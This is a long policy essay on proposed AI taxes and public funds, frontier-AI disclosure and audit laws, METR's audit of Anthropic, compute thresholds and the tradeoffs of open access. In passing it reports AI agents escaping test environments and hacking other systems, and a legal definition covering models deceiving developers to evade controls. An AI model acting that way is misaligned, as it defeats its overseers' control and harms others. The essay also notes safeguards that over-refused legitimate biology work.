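Bernie Sanders appealed to the origin of the data when his Senate office announced the bill in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, saying, "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." But the tax does not depend on data. It covers companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that, for AI services, the model must also have taken more than a set amount of computing power to train. A data-centre owner could therefore owe half its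 shares even if it has never trained a model.

Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million for the public to own half, which would reduce an investor's 10 percent stake to 5 percent. The tax would be due 90 days after the bill became law or after the company grew large enough to owe it. A company that also has other businesses, as Google does, would have to separate them so that the public received shares only in the AI part.

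Sanders's office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Each year the fund would pay out 5 percent, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. The bill doesn't guarantee that sum. If the shares lost half their value, the payment would fall to about $500. The companies' dividends might also be too small to cover the payments. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 percent in ten years.

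A smaller stake would matter because the bill relies on the shares for control as well as income. An independent commission would vote the shares to block company decisions that hurt Americans. It would have seven members, including one with expertise in AI safety, and no more than four from the same party. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Their duties would cover public safety, workers' welfare, competition, the environment and the fund's finances.

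Avi-Yonah (2026) notes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* that the professors' design gives the public matching shares in each existing class. The public would therefore get half the votes even at a company whose founders hold shares with extra voting power. With exactly half, the commission could defeat an ordinary motion but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. Shareholders usually vote on matters such as directors and mergers, so the commission's influence over the release of a dangerous model would mostly depend on whom it could put on the board. The shares could still give the public more influence over safety than a levy would.

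Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors in June. Smaller public stakes have wider support. President Trump has proposed one without specifying its size, and according to the bill's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested public funds that would invest in AI. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) goes further, claiming a "bipartisan consensus" for public co-ownership. Rival plans from Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman are some evidence of agreement among politicians and executives, but they don't show how many voters favour a public stake, or whether those voters would accept one as large as 50 percent.

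### Who would bear the cost

Companies would probably pass at least part of a levy on to customers. A 1.5 percent levy, passed on in full, would add about 30 cents to a €20 monthly subscription. Some people would find it fair for AI users to support the sources that AI learned from, much as buyers of recorders pay private-copying levies. But the customers would include schools and the volunteers who maintain those sources, so a legislature might want to exempt them.

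A tax paid in shares would fall on investors rather than raise the cost of answering a question, and investors might then put less money into young companies. An investor offered 20 percent of a promising start-up would have to allow for owning only 10 percent once its sales reached $200 million. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved but kept its management or most of its shareholders in the United States. It has no obvious remedy for founders starting their next company in another country.

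### Effects on competition

Any payment for training data could protect companies that are already rich. A fixed fee of $50 million would be trivial for Google but would prevent most start-ups from training a model. A percentage of revenue is much fairer to newcomers, because a company with no sales owes nothing. It still takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. A levy of 1.5 percent takes half the profit of a company that keeps 3 percent of its revenue as profit, but a twentieth of the profit of one that keeps 30 percent.

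Open Future's exemptions would help researchers and open-source developers, and a data trust could help new companies by giving them a collection they could not afford to build. The Sanders bill handles small companies less well. A company would owe nothing until its AI sales reached $200 million, when it would owe half its shares. Owners near the threshold would have a strong reason to hold back sales or split the company. A tax that took a few percent of the shares at each of several revenue levels would reduce that incentive.

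### A government that owns what it regulates

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government with a stake in AI companies could not regulate them neutrally, since it also buys from, taxes and investigates them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a reason never to let them fail. The fund's payments to the public give grounds for this worry. If a strict safety rule cut the value of the $7 trillion fund by a tenth, annual payments would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 a person, and voters would notice that loss more readily than an accident the rule had prevented.

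Defenders reply that public bodies already own shares without taking over the economy. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and Norway's national fund. They also expect a stake created by Congress to come with rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. The bill itself bars the fund from bailing out AI companies. But CalPERS does not regulate the companies it invests in, and Norway's fund began with revenue from oil that the state already controlled. Owning half of a single industry creates a much larger conflict of interest. The FCC's use of ABC's licences also gives reason to doubt that formal independence would protect the commission from a determined president.

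A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when their prices rise, which could make it less willing to regulate those companies. Critics fear this conflict of interest, but the companies may welcome it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. Non-voting shares would reduce the danger that officials interfere with a chatbot's politics, but the government would still have a financial interest in the companies' success. A levy creates a weaker version of the same conflict, since libraries and broadcasters that came to depend on it would lose money if AI sales fell.

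### Contributors who would get nothing

Keller criticises India's plan because its royalties would go only to registered rightholders, which leaves out most of the people who made the commons. Open Future's proposal to give stewards a share would partly remedy this by supporting the sites where volunteers work, but it would pay the volunteers nothing. That may be the best a fund can do, and many volunteers never wanted payment.

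The Sanders dividend would cover everyone living in the United States, whether or not their unpaid work helped train the models. It would exclude an editor in Kenya whose articles trained the same models. A European fund could have the same gap if it paid only European institutions, since its money would come from models trained on work from all over the world. Keller therefore wants the rules of any levy to set the share that goes to cultural institutions serving several countries.

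## Disclosure and audit rules that frontier developers already face

None of these five schemes has become law, but frontier developers already have legal duties to publish information and report it to governments. At least one has also let outsiders examine its internal research data. The table sets out the main rules in the European Union, California and New York as of December 2026. Training is measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

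| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Who receives the information | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Supplying such a model in the EU; the guideline is more than 10²³ training operations | Summary of training content, copyright policy, technical documents | The public (summary), the Commission, companies that build on the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
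| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Testing, risk reduction, security, reports of serious incidents | The Commission | The same |
| California AB 2013 | Offering generative AI to Californians | Summary of training data | The public | None in the law itself |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; some duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | The public and the state's emergency office | $1 million per violation |
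| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

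New York and California set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. A company that discovers one on 1 March 2027 must tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California requires the company to warn the authorities within 24 hours. California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so a developer can get an alarming result from such a test without having to report it as an incident.

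### The Commission's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing training-data summary is not always a breach.

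Most leading Western developers have signed the Commission's code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for the use of independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions, for example when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both.

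Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each training token. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. That comes to about 8 × 10²² operations, just under the Commission's guideline, so the model probably needs no summary under the Act. The largest version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and took about 10²⁴ operations, which is enough to require a summary but well below the threshold for systemic risk.

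### Data origin or risk

The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give different reasons for the two sets of EU duties. According to recital 107, the training summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. A newspaper that finds its website listed, for example, has reason to investigate further. The recital does not present the summary as something a company owes the public for using the public's work.

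The duties for systemic risk address dangers such as those listed in Recital 110: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, easier access to chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. These duties could apply to a model trained entirely on text its developer had bought.

California's two laws divide in the same way. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. New York modelled the final version of its act on SB 53 and adopted the same focus.

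AB 2013 comes closest to requiring disclosure about the commons. One of the twelve topics developers must cover is whether their datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain. Almost every developer will report protected material, because a single copyrighted page means the data is not entirely in the public domain. There is also no separate category for openly licensed work, so a company that trained only on Wikipedia and one that trained only on newspapers could both truthfully report copyrighted data.

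Neither the EU summary requirement nor AB 2013 depends on whether a model was trained on commons-derived data. A company that trains a model on licensed archives and one that trains an equally large model on Wikipedia and nineteenth-century novels must both describe their data and, if they are large enough, report on safety. They must disclose where the data came from, but its origin creates no further duty to pay, provide access or run a test.

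The AI Act exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing most of the technical documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary because, according to recital 104, releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data.

### What the training summaries reveal

The Commission's template is more demanding than the published summaries suggest. It calls for developers that crawl the web to list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken. Small companies may list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that had crawled 20 million domains would list two million, and a website owner could search the list in seconds. A small wiki that supplied little text would probably still be missing.

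AIAL, the group that grades the summaries, found no such list in any of them, so the summaries lack detail partly because companies didn't complete the template. The template is also vague in places. Its middle bracket for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so two companies can tick the same box even if one has 10,000 times as much data as the other.

Based on AIAL's running list, about 63 percent of the models that need a summary have one. The figure is rough because one summary can cover a whole family of models and AIAL had to judge which models need one. Accuracy is harder to measure than completeness. For example, OpenAI gives an implausibly early start date for its crawling. Outsiders cannot tell whether the date is a mistake or the company acquired older data, but the Commission can now ask.

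### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. It is the third edition of an index led by Stanford researchers. The index lists 100 kinds of information and gives a company one point for each kind it discloses. The list covers the data, labour and computing power behind a model; the model's capabilities and risks; and how people use it.

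| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The average score on the index was just over 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. The average fell partly because the researchers revised the indicators, added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and stopped scoring BigCode, an open project that had come first in 2024. Without the three added companies, the average would have been about 46. The scores of individual companies are better evidence of a real decline, although the new indicators affect them too. Meta's fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

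The index measures disclosure, not safety or honesty. A company earns the same point for describing a weak safeguard as for describing a good one. The 2025 edition came out before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone, so it mainly shows what companies disclosed before most of these laws had force. Several companies left out more than half of what the researchers looked for.

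### Early enforcement

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The reported concern is safety, although gaps in the training summaries would be easier to prove.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 lets each company write the framework it must follow, which gives companies a reason to draft theirs loosely.

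The public cannot yet judge how well incident reporting works, because reports under SB 53 are confidential and California's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. AB 2013 is even weaker because it has no penalty of its own, so an official would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices. xAI is also challenging the act in court.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

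A company that writes its own report chooses what to include, and an outside audit can test those choices. METR did this in the autumn of 2026, when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That question matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented". METR had access to data on each stage of training, the computing power devoted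 to each stage, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether a conclusion depended on the removed material.

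Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

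The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result may not extend to more complex work, because the tests have clear answers.

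METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic staff had no agreed figure. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

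### What the audit corrected

The audit corrected Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research, a problem readers could not have noticed from the company's own report. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup but put it at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

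METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a May review, METR (2026) had also said that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

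### What Anthropic redacted

The public can check only part of the audit. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

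Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same, and that would increase the danger the audit was meant to assess. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how many served only that purpose. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

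On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify, but that the missing information was too sensitive to share. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

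Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse for the reason Anthropic gave, because a committee that keeps the report secret would not speed up any competitor, though Anthropic could still fear a leak. The European Commission has more power than Byrne because it can fine a company that withholds information it needs to enforce the AI Act. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it is doubtful how far the Commission could demand data about a model that a company uses only for its own research. SB 53 covers internal use, but it only requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their own risk assessments.

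Annual audits in Illinois will raise the same questions about access and redaction. Even if the auditor is independent, a company that can refuse its requests and redact the published report keeps much of the control over what the audit achieves. METR worked without a fee, but commercial auditors usually depend on the companies they examine for income and may want to be hired again. One solution would be for the auditor to send the full report to a regulator and publish a shorter version.

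### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require more of frontier developers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that he set out five kinds of regulation on 30 November and said Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of them. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that frontier developers assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside the company. It also proposes that the government be able to block risky training.

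The fifth proposal would slow the use of AI to build better AI. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help develop the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Amodei's argument rests on danger and speed. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. METR's findings support the case for evaluators inside companies in particular, because Anthropic was already using its most advanced models in its research before the public knew what they could do.

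David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October, Sacks had objected that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, though he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

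Sacks also thinks companies worried about speed can slow down by themselves. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks answered "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, likewise said the companies were responsible for making AI safe, and he opposed a moratorium partly because of competition from China. But a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to others, much as a drug company that pays into the Cali Fund gives its rivals an advantage. This is a reason for a common rule even if the companies are sincere.

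Sacks cites competition and the cost to start-ups, while Johnson cites corporate responsibility and rivalry with China. Neither they nor Amodei bases an argument on where the training data came from.

The accusation of regulatory capture is stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than others. METR's work on Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Even if a similar audit cost $1 million, that would be 0.2 percent of a company's $500 million revenue, though its own staff would also have to spend time on the audit. A compulsory three-month wait could cost a small company far more, especially if it was running out of money. A threshold based on both revenue and computing power would protect most start-ups from both requirements, and SB 53 already uses one for its more demanding duties.

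## Which developers a data-based duty would reach, and where access conflicts with safety

SB 53 applies to companies based on their computing power and revenue, while a law based on the commons argument would apply based on where their training data came from. Four hypothetical developers show how much this choice matters.

The web company sells a frontier model that it trained mostly on open web pages. The licensed-data company also sells a frontier model, but trained it mostly on synthetic text and archives it paid for. The nonprofit gives away a small model trained on Wikipedia and old books. The tuning firm fine-tunes another developer's open model on hospital records and sells it to clinics. The table shows which triggers each developer meets.

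| Developer | Over half commons-derived data | 10²⁶ training operations | $500 million revenue | Commercial supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web company | Yes (80%) | Yes (5 × 10²⁶) | Yes ($20 billion) | Yes |
| Licensed-data company | No (30%) | Yes (2 × 10²⁶) | Yes ($4 billion) | Yes |
| Nonprofit | Yes (100%) | No (8 × 10²²) | No ($3 million in grants) | No |
| Tuning firm | Unclear | No (10²² of its own) | No ($40 million) | Yes |

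### Mistakes each trigger would make

A law on safety testing should cover both frontier companies, because either company's model might help someone make a weapon. A duty triggered by the use of commons-derived data would miss the company that trains on licensed data. It would also require the nonprofit to pay for weapons-risk testing of a model about as capable as a small one from 2023.

The data trigger also works poorly for payment. Suppose the licensed-data company trained on 30 trillion tokens and the nonprofit on 2 trillion. The company would have taken 9 trillion tokens from the commons, more than four times as many as the nonprofit, but under the 50 percent test only the nonprofit would owe anything. A law could drop that test and cover any use of the commons, but it would then reach nearly every developer and need another criterion to separate large developers from small ones.

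A firm may add no commons-derived data when it tunes a model that got 70 percent of its training text from the open web. If the law counts only the data the firm added, a company could avoid the duty by having a separate business do the pre-training. If the law also counts the original data, the firm has to find out what the original developer trained on, which that developer may never have published.

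A trigger based on either computing power or revenue would single out the two frontier companies, but only because both are large on both measures. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale would escape a revenue trigger. Commercial supply is a poor trigger for safety duties because it covers every small business that sells a chatbot but not a model that a company uses only for its own research. It is a sensible trigger for payment, because the three sellers would owe something and the nonprofit would not.

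None of the four triggers handles safety well when a firm tunes an open model. Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse a model depends on what safeguards its developer adds and how it tests them. A firm that tunes an open model can remove those safeguards with very little computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws bind only model developers, whereas SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered companies that supply computing power.

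### How the laws count computing power

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. So a company can't get under the threshold by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning. New York largely follows California's definitions.

The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, is also cumulative, and the AI Act's recitals include the computing power used to generate synthetic data. A company that used 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and 4 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic text for the training would exceed the threshold only because of the synthetic text. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a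 third of the original computing power. If the tuning firm's original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵, about a thousand times what it used.

### Why thresholds go out of date

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relays the company's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest, could have used more. The disclosure therefore shows that SB 53 misses some very capable models, though not necessarily those two.

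The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the licensed-data company's model a year later with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold, and after about 20 months with 10²⁵. The most advanced models may stay above the threshold as companies spend more on them, while new models as dangerous as last year's fall below it.

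Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thought this tenfold cut would affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, although outsiders can't check the comparison. The cut would offset only about 15 months of progress at the sixfold annual rate.

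McCandlish blamed the 10²⁶ computing threshold for a gap that appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But the law also makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, so lowering the computing threshold might not have been enough to make OpenAI report the hack.

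Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year as computing power gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would reduce paperwork but miss more of the efficient models. A threshold set relative to the largest training run has the same drawback, because it rises whenever one company spends more.

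Measures of pre-training have a related weakness, because they can miss gains in capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning can account for such gains. A data trigger would miss them too, since a developer can make a model much more capable without changing how much of its training text came from the commons.

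Testing what a model can do avoids these problems, but a regulator can't test every model to find out whether the law applies to it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using training compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Regulators can set the threshold low, because a harmless model that exceeds it only needs an evaluation.

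### Four forms of access

An access duty could mean several things, and they carry very different risks.

The mildest form of access is free or low-cost use of a model that the developer runs on its own machines. Because the developer still controls the model, it can refuse dangerous requests and close an abuser's account. The main difficulty is cost. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A student who asks 20 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per question and 500 per answer, would use about $17 worth a month. Free access for ten million such students would come to about $2 billion a year at list price, though Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower.

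Researcher access lets vetted outsiders study a model more closely than customers can, for example by examining its weights or using it without some safeguards. The risk of this access depends on how well the developer chooses researchers and guards against leaks. Vetting also tends to favour well-known institutions, so a scientist at a small university may wait longer than one at a famous laboratory, even if the first is more careful.

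Open weights give people the most freedom and the developer the least control. Anyone with suitable chips can run the model, change it and train away its refusals. If someone later discovers a dangerous capability, the developer can't recall the copies.

Releasing training data is usually less dangerous than releasing a trained model. Someone who downloaded the licensed-data company's training text would still need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model on it as the company did. Privacy and ownership are bigger obstacles to release, since the text may include customers' chats and archives that the company has no right to publish. Commons-derived data raises fewer of these problems, though a collection might still gather hazardous material in one place.

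### The split release of Claude Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has tried to give the public wide access to a model while limiting its most dangerous uses. In April 2026 it unveiled Claude Mythos but said it could not release the model because it could become a powerful tool for hackers (The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026)). A preview went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

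In June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed requests on certain topics to a weaker model. Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and says that less than 5 percent of sessions are affected on average.

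People in the restricted fields bear a heavier burden than that average suggests. A biologist could run into safeguards every day that a novelist might never encounter. In August, Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that the first version refused many legitimate requests.

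The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

An access duty could conflict with this arrangement. A duty to offer everyone the same product would forbid offering two versions. A duty to publish weights would be worse, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so publishing Fable's weights would in effect release Mythos. A duty to offer Fable cheaply would not conflict with the arrangement.

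### The case for open weights

Cheap access to a model leaves people dependent on the company, which can raise its price, change its rules or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, a hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. Researchers can study the model's internals without asking permission, and speakers of a language the company neglects can adapt the model to it. Publishing weights is also a fitting way to give back to the commons, because its contributors shared their own work.

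Supporters of open release can also point to the power that restricted release gives developers. Anthropic, for example, decides who may use its strongest tools for finding software flaws. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need such a tool as much as a bank does but be less able to get through an application. If attackers can get similar capabilities from other developers, denying them to defenders makes everyone less safe.

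An open model is less useful to people who can't run it. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that a model can have an open licence and still be out of reach for most people because others control the computing power and expertise. He notes that no AI system has yet been formally recognised under the international standard for digital public goods. In another foreword, the Asian Development Bank warns that requiring full openness could increase misuse and so harm the public interest.

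The disagreement depends largely on how much a release would add to what attackers can already get. The nonprofit's small model would add almost nothing, so its weights should be public. Public weights for Mythos would help criminals as well as hospitals, and nobody could reverse the release. A law could require open weights only for models that pass tests for dangerous capabilities, but that would exclude many of the models people most want.

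Delaying release is a possible compromise. If a company published a model's weights two years after first selling it, defenders would have time to fix many of the software flaws the model could find. Delay would do less to reduce the risk from biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for a pathogen.

### Audits and disclosure

Outside inspection conflicts with safety much less than open release does, because an auditor can examine a dangerous model without giving it to anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

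Every outsider with access still gives thieves another possible way to steal the model. An auditor can reduce that risk by working on the company's machines and taking no copy of the weights. The company can also divide the work among auditors, since someone checking where the data came from needs contracts and crawling records, while someone checking for weapons capability needs the model. Neither has to learn everything about how the model was built, which also protects trade secrets.

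Developers can also disclose information to the state without making it public. The California Legislature, for example, exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records law. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. The checking was weak at first. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

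California may go further. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The proposed baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, so unless the requirements increase with risk, the tuning firm could face much the same costs as a frontier company.

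### Different triggers for different duties

A legislature doesn't have to choose one trigger for everything. It could attach each duty to the fact that gives rise to it:

| Duty | Trigger | Which of the four developers would owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, incident reports and outside audits | Dangerous capability, with 10²⁵ operations as a first filter | Web company and licensed-data company |
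| Payment to those who maintain the commons | Commercial supply of a model trained on public content | Web company, licensed-data company and tuning firm |
| Payment for server costs | Heavy crawling | Any that crawl heavily |
| Description of training data | Public release or sale | All four, with a short form for the smaller two |

The tuning firm would also need a safety duty if its changes removed safeguards or added a dangerous capability, no matter how little computing power the changes took.

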